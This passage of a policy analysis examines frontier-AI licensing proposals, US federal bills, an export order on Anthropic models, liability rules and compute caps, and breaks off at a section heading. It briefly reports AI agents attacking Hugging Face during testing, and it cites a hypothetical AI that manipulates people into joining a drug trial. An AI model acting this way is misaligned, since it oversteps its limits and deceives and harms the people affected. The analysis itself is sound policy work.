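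Agreement on frameworks is therefore unlikely to prevent audits. The worry is that states will require audits, which can make a weak framework look more respectable, but never require tests of the model.

Outside evaluation under the EU Code departs further from the duty to publish and follow a framework, because the evaluators have to meet a state-of-the-art standard that the company didn't write. But the company still receives the results, compares them with its own risk tiers, and decides whether to release the model. Connecticut's verifiers would use criteria from outside the company, but only for companies that volunteer.

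An evaluation would start to replace the duty to publish and follow a framework if a law specified what must happen after a bad result, regardless of what the developer's framework allowed. Some of the federal bills would do this by combining tests with a power to block a model.

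## Licensing and the power to block a model

The outside evaluator in the biology example got the model to complete 45 tasks, more than twice the company's threshold of 20. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the company could raise its threshold to 50 and release the model. A licensing law would give that decision to a government agency instead.

### How a licence would work

A licensing law needs a trigger, the point at which a developer must apply for a license. It could be the start of a large training run, the first use of a model inside the company, or the model's release. An early trigger can prevent more harm, but it gives the agency less evidence for its decision, because no one can test a model before it has been trained.

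Suppose a developer needs a licence to release a model. It applies with its test results, a description of its safeguards and evidence that the weights would be hard to steal. The agency, or an evaluator working for it, repeats some of the tests and compares the results with a standard set by the law or the agency. The standard might be that the model completes no more than 20 tasks, even after an expert has tried to get around its refusals. If the model completed 45, the agency could refuse the licence or grant it on conditions, such as offering the model only to vetted laboratories until the safeguards improve. If someone later found an easy way around the safeguards, the agency could suspend or withdraw the licence.

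An agency could instead license the company. It would check the company's staff, security and management, then let the company release models without seeking approval for each one. Governments license banks roughly this way, whereas they approve medicines one at a time. Licensing companies is cheaper than approving each model, and it deals with dangers that no test of a model reveals, such as poor security. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, possibly without realising it.

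A weaker rule lets a developer go ahead unless the government objects in time. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger notify the government, wait (usually 30 days), and can then complete the deal unless officials take further action.

The choice between approval and objection matters most when the agency is overworked or unsure. Suppose developers submit twelve models a year and the agency has time to review eight. The other four have to wait if every model needs approval, but are released unreviewed if silence counts as permission. Or suppose testers try 100 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. A 1% success rate is still quite possible, because at that rate they would fail all 100 times about 37% of the time. The agency could refuse the model on that ground if developers have to convince it that the model is safe, but probably not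 if it has to prove the model is dangerous.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put licensing on the political agenda in May 2023, when he proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework that September. It proposed an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A licensed company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents.

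Those conditions overlap heavily with what the state laws now require in developers' safety frameworks. The main difference is that the oversight body could have refused a licence to a company whose programmes were poor.

Two more proposals followed in 2024, but neither became law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill that combined permits with emergency powers for the government to deal with imminent threats. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a detailed commentary on the draft, notes that it also included civil and criminal liability. Late that year, a bill in the U.S. Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

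Licensing lost support partly because critics suspected OpenAI of wanting to shut out smaller rivals. Open-source developers also feared that they could never meet the conditions, and voluntary frameworks gave companies and governments a less drastic option to agree on. Then the politics changed. CSIS describes a federal government that worries about overregulation and actively opposes state laws on frontier AI, while international meetings turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. In May 2025, Altman himself told senators that requiring government approval for releases would be disastrous for American leadership.

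The framework laws can't have caused this decline, because California didn't enact SB 53 until September 2025. Earlier voluntary frameworks might have contributed. Also that September, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a narrower bill that would have required developers to let the Department of Energy test their most advanced models before release.

### New York's register

New York's RAISE Act contains the state rule that looks most like a licence. It bars a large frontier developer from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

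This is registration rather than licensing, because the office has no safety standard it could use to refuse a company. The developer whose model completed 45 biology tasks could register as easily as one with a harmless model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviews the three state laws and describes them as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A fairly short amendment could turn the register into a licensing system. If the disclosure statement had to include test results for each model, and the office could reject the statement when the results exceeded a limit, the ban on operating without a statement would become a ban on operating without approval. The legislature would also have to let the office suspend a statement when new evidence appeared.

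The office probably couldn't use its disclosure powers to make these changes by rule, especially since lawmakers had deleted from the same Act a ban on unreasonably risky releases. But if the legislature chose licensing, the office would already have a list of the companies and a way to charge them for its work.

### The export order on Mythos and Fable

The federal government has already blocked frontier models without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied but said the government's rationale was wrong, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*.

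The government used its export control powers. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain how the order applied to employees in Anthropic's own offices. It is less clear how well this law fits a customer who only sends questions to a model and never receives its weights. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, examined the legal basis for the controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* and described them as "unprecedented".

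The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The block had lasted 18 days. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, half of it from foreign users of the blocked models, an order of that length would cost about $1.2 billion:

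$50 billion × 0.5 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.2 billion

That is more than a thousand times California's maximum fine for violating SB 53. A government that can block a model therefore has far more influence over its developer than one that can only fine the developer for breaking its framework.

Export law is still a poor substitute for a licence. The order depended on who was using the models, so it did nothing to stop an American from misusing them. Export rules also contain no safety test designed for frontier models, so it is hard for a developer to know in advance what would satisfy the government.

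*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as the Trump administration's current de facto approach, although Congress has never enacted it. If this is right, developers should compare a licensing law with this informal system rather than with freedom to release. A good statute would give them published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal.

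### Four federal proposals

Between September and December 2026, members of Congress worked on four proposals that would let the government block a model.

| | Senate draft | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Senator Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Representative Trahan |
| Regulator | Under negotiation in September | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
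| Who tests the model | Under negotiation in September | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Power to block | Government could block some models it judged unsafe | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt | Government could block dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden | Left in place | Left in place | Left in place |
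| Status | Negotiators had published no text by mid-September | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised in November |

The Senate draft would create a duty of care for only the most capable models, requiring developers to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have. Klobuchar, the senior Democrat among them, wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

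Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the four with a full licensing system. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the bill on 3 December. Under the bill, the developer in the biology example would have to keep its model off the market until the regulator approved it, whatever threshold its own framework set. An approved outside organisation would test the model, as in the Connecticut pilot, but the developer couldn't opt out.

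The SAFE AI Act goes further in some respects. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. The biology model might fail before most of the company's own employees could use it. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would also require developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Following a framework alone wouldn't entitle a developer to release a model.

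Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If Congress enacted it in March 2027, the ordinary testing rules would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. Anthropic had announced Mythos only eight months before they wrote, so developers could release several generations of models before the rules applied.

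Congresswoman Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, making it the least prescriptive of the three bills published by December. The original July version shows how a system with binding standards could still use frameworks. It would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers, according to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The verifiers would have assessed whether each very large developer's framework, if followed, was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. According to FAI, a think tank that favoured the bill, a separate auditor would have checked that the company followed its framework.

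Under that version, raising the biology threshold from 20 tasks to 50 could have led a verifier to reject the framework. Commerce could have stopped the model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The July bill thus extends the publish-and-follow duty and adds an emergency power to stop a model. The revised version appears to keep much of that design.

Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift that none of the three later bills would override stronger state laws. The shift may be partly due to who sponsored the bills. The Senate draft, which would override state laws, comes from negotiations led partly by the Republican majority leader, while Democrats wrote or co-wrote the other three.

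All four proposals face the same January 2027 deadline as the original FRONTIER Act. SAFE is the only one of the three later bills with formal bipartisan support, through Republican Celeste Maloy. Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, isn't a sponsor of the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking. A Democratic House may welcome these bills, but they would also need Senate support and the president's signature.

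The Senate negotiators probably have the best chance of getting a bill to a vote, because they include the majority leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Cruz cancelled an earlier committee session before the August recess, but said in September that the committee might soon consider a bill. The Senate draft also fits better than the other three with the White House's stated wish to override state laws. The administration's own order to Anthropic suggests the administration wouldn't necessarily object to a power to block models.

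### Protecting incumbents

Licensing can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If an application costs $10 million, that is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 2% for one with $500 million. The larger company might welcome the rule because the fee takes a hundred times more of its smaller rival's revenue. Exempting small companies solves this problem but also exempts any small company that builds a dangerous model.

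Large developers could also influence the agency from within, since it would depend on them for information and might recruit many of its experts from them. SAFE's plan to place government evaluators inside companies would give the evaluators better access, but they might start to see their hosts as colleagues. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. A new law could have that effect if it replaced broad powers, like those the government used in June, with narrower ones. The bill is the clearest recent counterexample to critics' fear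 in 2023 that large companies would promote strict licensing to keep out competitors.

After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's attempt to shape the law is also a form of capture, but it is not evidence that incumbents want strict licences. Critics of licensing should worry at least as much about a licence that is too easy to get, because a company could then tell the public, and perhaps a court, that the government had approved its model.

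Letting companies set the standard themselves carries a similar risk without the official scrutiny. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to require independent evaluations and to give the government, rather than AI companies, the power to set binding safety standards.

### Staff and delay

A licensing agency needs people who can judge frontier models, and governments have few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for approving releases, warns that such a system would bind developers only as far as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation allows. But it notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government tests might be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry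 of private assessors.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and the agency tests every model for the EU Code's four main risks. If a team of six needs 20 business days for each test, the work comes to 1,600 team-days:

5 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 1,600

With 250 working days a year, the agency would need seven teams, or 42 people. That is close to the 38 people who worked on AI safety at the European AI Office in July 2026. The cost would be small for the American government, but the agency could have difficulty recruiting people whom developers would pay far more. Releases tend to come in bursts, so the agency would need some spare staff to avoid a queue.

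Private verifiers can pay experts more than the government can. FAI argues that the July FRONTIER Act would use the industry's expertise and competitive incentives while leaving Commerce to license the verifiers. But verifiers could compete by being lenient, and the government would still need enough experts to notice when they did. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, argues that the bill gives little attention to the office that would do this work.

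Delay is a real cost even with enough staff. For the $50 billion developer, which loses about $9.6 million for each week that a model is late, a 60-day review would cost roughly $82 million. If the review could prevent a $1 billion disaster, it would have to do so about 8% of the time to justify that cost:

$82 million ÷ $1 billion ≈ 8%

If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the figure falls to about 0.08%. So a long review makes little sense for a model that could cause only moderate damage, but can be worthwhile for one that could start an epidemic. The calculation leaves out deaths, which strengthen the case for review, and the benefits customers lose while they wait, which weaken it.

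An agency could reduce the delay by starting its tests before the developer finished the model. It could also use a shorter procedure for minor updates and for models no more capable than ones it had already approved. For this, it could adapt the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, but it would have to make that comparison itself.

### Open-weight models and internal use

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Withdrawing its licence later achieves little, because people can keep and share their copies. In July 2026, two House members proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers could do this to models running on their own computers, but not to copies on other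 people's.

The agency can effectively block an open-weight model only before release, which is a reason for a stricter test. But an American licence can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights. If a Chinese model that completes 45 biology tasks is already free to download, blocking an American model with the same ability mainly hurts the American company. Blocking makes more sense when the new model offers dangerous help that people can't already get. The agency would have to keep checking what is freely available, and its standard would become weaker as foreign models improved.

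Requiring a license only for releases would also miss dangers inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when no customer had access to the experimental models. The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release wouldn't have prevented that, and such a rule might encourage companies to keep their most dangerous models for their own use.

SAFE comes closer, because government evaluators would test models before internal deployment. Their evaluation might still come too late if running an experimental model in a test doesn't count as deployment. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that a company used only internally, which could stop a second incident but probably not the first. Licensing training itself would be the surest way to cover such tests, but the agency would have to decide before anyone knows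 what the model can do.

### Frameworks as evidence for a licence

Published safety frameworks would give a licensing agency some of the information it needs, but very little of it concerns a particular model.

| What the agency needs to know | What a published framework tells it |
|---|---|
| Which dangers the developer looks for | Usually a list of the main ones |
| Which results would be too dangerous | The developer's own thresholds, if they are precise |
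| How this model performed | Nothing, because the results come later |
| Whether the safeguards work | Which safeguards the developer plans to use |
| Whether the weights are secure | A general description of the developer's security |
| Who can stop a release | The people or committees responsible |

The transparency reports that the state laws require add summaries of the results. An agency deciding on the biology model would also need the test logs, access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and time to run its own tests.

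Frameworks would be more useful for writing the standard. An agency could compare several developers' thresholds, ask why they differed and adopt the best parts. It shouldn't license each developer against that developer's own threshold, because a company that expected its next model to complete 45 tasks would have an incentive to set the threshold at 50. For the same reason, companies could become less candid in their frameworks once they knew that a licensing agency would read them.

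The EU Code's model reports are closer to a licence application, because they include full test results and the developer's case for release. The AI Office already receives much of the evidence a licensing agency would want, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the office to read it.

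## Strict liability and the duty of care

Liability law, like the framework laws, leaves the decision to release a model to the developer, but the developer may have to pay for harm the model causes. How much it expects to pay depends on what an injured person has to prove.

### What a claimant must prove

Suppose the model in the biology example completes 35 of the 100 tasks, and the developer releases it with only a keyword filter as a safeguard. A user gets around the filter, makes a toxin with the model's help and poisons 30 people, who sue the developer.

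Under *negligence*, the ordinary rule for accidents, the victims must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and that it breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable developer would have done. They must also prove that the breach caused their injuries and that the law compensates injuries of that kind.

*Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. American law applies it to defective products and to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite.

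| | Negligence | Defective product | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victims prove carelessness? | Yes | No | No |
| Must they prove a defect? | No | Yes | No |
| What must have caused the injury? | The carelessness | The defect | The activity |

In many states, strict product liability for a design defect is close to liability for carelessness, because victims prove the defect by pointing to a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used. The law is also unsettled on when an AI model counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in Garcia v. Character.AI, a case about a chatbot, the court let a product liability claim proceed.

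A statute that creates a duty of care establishes only the first of the four elements of a negligence case. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a Senate draft that includes such a duty. If victims could sue under it, they would still have to show what a reasonable developer would have done.

### Weil's case for strict liability

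The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a tiger. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it bites a neighbour, no matter how carefully they caged it.

Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask a narrow question. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests and added the usual safeguards, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. Weil thinks a developer that took all the standard precautions would probably escape liability if someone broke through its safeguards, even if its engineers had expected them to fail.

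The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has proposed a model bill on strict liability for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims can't see how a company designed, trained and tested its AI model, so they may be unable to prove negligence or a defect even where there was one.

Strict liability also makes use of what developers know. The company, rather than a regulator, has to work out which safeguards are worth their cost, and it has a reason to look for safeguards that no rule mentions.

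### A $5 million safeguard

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected cost is $10 million a year:

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

A safeguard costing $5 million a year would remove the risk. A company that had to pay for all the harm would buy it, because it would save $5 million a year on average.

A single $1 million fine gives the company no such reason. Even if California were certain to catch it, the company would save $4 million by leaving out the safeguard and paying the fine. It would owe nothing under SB 53 if its framework had never promised the safeguard.

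In principle, negligence should work as well as strict liability here, because a court that compared a $5 million precaution with a $10 million expected loss would find the company careless for not taking the precaution. But the victims would have to discover that the safeguard existed and persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have used it. If they had a 30% chance of doing both, the company would expect to pay only $3 million a year. The safeguard would save the company money only if that chance were above 50%.

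| Rule | Expected annual cost of going without the safeguard | Does the $5 million safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, company can pay in full | $10 million | Yes |
| Negligence, 30% chance of proof | $3 million | No |
| Strict liability, company has $2 billion | $2 million | No |
| One certain $1 million fine | $1 million | No |

The two rules differ even more when no safeguard can reduce the risk. Suppose the model earns the company $8 million a year. Under negligence, a careful company pays no damages, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects a net loss of $2 million a year, so it holds the model back. Weil wants companies to face that decision.

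But society loses by the delay if customers gain another $20 million a year that the company can't charge for. Weil replies that customers would pay higher prices for a model that was worth the risk. This is plausible for a business product, but less so for a model that speeds up medical research or one the developer gives away.

### Harm that no company could pay for

The third row of the table shows what happens when the harm exceeds a company's assets. A company with $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion, so a 1-in-1,000 risk costs it at most $2 million a year:

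0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

The company would need at least $5 billion in assets before the safeguard made financial sense. Larger developers face the same problem with larger disasters. If a pandemic would cause $1 trillion in damage, a company with $50 billion in assets behaves as though 95% of that damage didn't exist. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, it also has no financial reason to prevent an even bigger one.

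This is a serious weakness, because the disasters the framework laws are meant to prevent may be ones no company could pay for. Weil accepts in the abstract of his main paper on the subject, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that most of the expected harm from AI comes from cases where compensation wouldn't be feasible.

One of his two remedies is *compulsory insurance*. By February 2026 he was proposing requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026). An insurer covering the full $10 billion in the example would have to charge at least $10 million a year, but much less if the company bought the safeguard, so even the company with $2 billion would buy it. But the insurer would need to know that the risk was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100, and current tests can't establish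 that. No insurer could cover a $1 trillion pandemic either.

Weil's other remedy is *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation. He would impose them after a "near miss", a small harm suggesting that a much larger one could easily have happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the risk it took by using a system that deceives people.

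The calculation depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one. The developer has to pay $10 billion per near miss, which a few companies could afford:

$10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, each would have to cost the developer $1 trillion, so the threat of liability would fail. Weil accepts this and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, roughly as they approve drugs.

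In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore base damages on how closely the two risks are linked, which a jury would find hard to estimate.

American courts also restrict punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million in damage, a $10 billion award would be a thousand times the damage. The court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, which supports Weil's proposal, but he would extend that idea much further. He describes his remedies as far more controversial than his account of existing law.

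### Causation and open-weight models

Under strict liability, victims must still prove causation. In the poisoning case, the developer could argue that the poisoner would have found the same instructions elsewhere, or that a deliberate crime by a stranger breaks the chain of responsibility. The victims would have a better chance if they could obtain the poisoner's conversations with the model. Weil doubts that anyone could sue over diffuse harms such as election interference.

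Causation is harder to prove for open-weight models, because other people can alter them. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable for a modified copy. However, another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has "substantially altered" the model. If removing the safeguards counted as a substantial alteration, the exception would excuse the developer in one of the most predictable cases of misuse. A legislature could avoid this by making developers responsible for alterations they should have expected.

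Lawsuits can't address some effects of releasing a model's weights. Weil gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, which plausibly helped other developers catch up with the leading ones. If the added competitive pressure led a rival to rush out a dangerous product, the rival's victims couldn't realistically sue Meta. They would also struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with no assets in their country.

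Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability directly addresses developers' imposing risks on others without paying for them. His argument is convincing for harms between a few million and several billion dollars, where a victim can find the developer and the developer can pay, but van der Merwe and colleagues have the better case for pandemics.

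### A published framework in a lawsuit

A framework can help the people suing a developer or the developer itself.

A developer's safety framework is evidence of what the company knew. Suppose a developer is sued over an attack it did not intend. It might say that it couldn't have foreseen the attack, but its framework names biological weapons as a danger and sets more than 20 completed tasks as the point where stronger safeguards are needed, and its transparency report gives the result as 35. If the company had raised the threshold to 50 before the release, the victims' lawyer could still cite the old version and ask why the company changed it.

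A framework can also help a court judge whether a developer took reasonable care. The victims could show that other developers promised much stronger filters, or that this developer ignored its own rule. American courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard, because that would leave a company worse off for setting itself a high standard.

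Comparing a company with the rest of its industry can also favour the company. If every developer uses a keyword filter, a keyword filter starts to look reasonable. Courts have long recognised that a whole industry can be careless. In the T. J. Hooper case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although most other tugs didn't carry them either. This matters for AI because Stelling and colleagues gave even the best company frameworks low scores.

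SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care. To judge whether a developer had done so, the bill directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. These factors would not have been conclusive. The bill didn't impose strict liability, and only the state could have sued under this part of it.

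Weil quotes a letter about that bill in which Anthropic proposed something similar. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of best practices and the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that the best existing practices may not be good enough, in which case the victims would get nothing.

A statute can also protect developers from liability if they publish a framework. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026 and backed by OpenAI, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" on two conditions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report before the release. According to BillTrack50's summary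 of the bill, a developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules or signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The 30 poisoning victims could therefore still have sued for ordinary negligence. If the toxin had seriously injured 200 people, though, the developer would not have been liable for behaviour that was careless but not reckless. Those victims would have had to prove that it knew of a serious danger and ignored it. The score of 35 might be enough to prove this, but a company that had never run the biology test would be safer in court than one that had, which gives companies a reason not to test.

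Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which combined requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents with liability for certain harms to children.

### What the three state laws provide

None of the framework laws contains a shield like the one in SB 3444.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can victims sue for a violation of the law? | Only the Attorney General can seek the penalties | No | No |
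| Do other legal duties and remedies survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything about other causes of harm? | No | Developer may argue that someone or something else was responsible | Nothing in its sections on penalties and remedies |

All three laws use nearly the same words to preserve existing law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and doesn't limit existing rights or remedies. The poisoning victims could therefore still bring an ordinary negligence claim in any of these states, but they couldn't base it solely on the developer's failure to follow its framework.

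Under the text published by the New York State Senate, nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. The clause concedes less to developers than it appears to, because defendants can make that argument anyway and the clause doesn't require a court to accept it. By contrast, a separate California law, AB 316, bars a defendant from blaming the autonomy of its own AI system. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the defendant can still dispute causation or show that it used ordinary care.

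SB 53 might help victims show that a developer was careless. California courts can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Since SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, victims could argue that skipping a test promised in the framework triggers the presumption. The developer would answer that the broken rule came from the company rather than the legislature. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the legislature also declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That declaration creates no duty, but lawyers would still cite it in court.

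### American liability bills

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, on the same day that Newsom signed SB 53. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue under it, even over harm that occurred before it passed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for suing: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Because strict liability under the bill still requires a defect, the bill does not go as far as Weil's proposal. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

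The AI LEAD Act's sponsors were thinking mainly of chatbots and children, but its wording covers AI systems generally. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced. Senator Blackburn's March 2026 draft would also impose a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm, while letting states adopt stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

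The hacking incidents of that summer moved the debate towards frontier developers. On 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Six days later Lori Trahan, who was already sponsoring a federal framework bill, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Including third parties matters for a company like Hugging Face, which has no contract with the developer whose agents attacked it and so can't rely on a warranty or a customer agreement.

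### Europe's two directives

The EU tried to reform both fault-based and strict liability but completed only the strict liability reform. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so fault-based claims still depend on each country's law.

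The new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or causal link is likely may also benefit from a presumption.

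Someone poisoned in Europe could therefore ask for the model report that the developer prepared under the Code. That report contains far more than California's public summary. If the developer had breached Article 55, the victim could also argue that a defect should be presumed because the developer had broken a mandatory safety requirement. No court has decided whether Article 55 is such a requirement.

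The directive has gaps that matter for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hacked company would have to use other laws. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Developers of poorly understood models would probably try this defence, though member states may remove it.

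### Whether frameworks weaken liability

The duty to publish and follow a safety framework doesn't legally displace liability. The three state statutes preserve liability, and even proposals to override state AI rules tend to do so. Dean Ball's draft federal transparency statute would stop states from regulating how developers build and test models but keep the common law. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also left common-law remedies in place. Legislators still proposed liability in the bills of October 2026 despite agreement on frameworks, but none of those bills had become law by early December.

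The duty to publish and follow a safety framework probably strengthens negligence claims a little. Victims start with some evidence, because the largest developers must publish which dangers they looked for and what they found. More precise frameworks would help victims more, but the prospect of lawsuits gives companies another reason to keep them vague. Strict liability would weaken that reason, because a company that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less by hiding what it knew. It would still have some reason to hide it if courts could award punitive damages for ignoring a known danger.

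Treating a published framework as proof of reasonable care could weaken liability. SB 3444 would have come close to doing this by statute for the largest disasters, and a court could reach a similar result by accepting weak industry practice as the standard. Legislators could prevent both by following SB 1047's approach and stating that compliance with a framework is relevant to reasonable care but not conclusive.

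## Compute caps

A compute *cap* would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, however good the developer's safeguards were. California, New York and Illinois instead set a compute *threshold* of 10^26 operations. A developer may exceed it but must then publish and follow a framework, whether it uses 2 × 10^26 operations or 10^28. The EU's threshold of 10^25 also only triggers duties.

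A compute cap can allow a more capable model and forbid a less capable one. Suppose the law caps training at 10^26 operations. The cap would allow a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations that completes 45 of the 100 biology tasks, and forbid one that would use 2 × 10^26 and complete only 12. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that limiting what models can do would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. A government can, however, measure compute in advance.

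### How a cap would work

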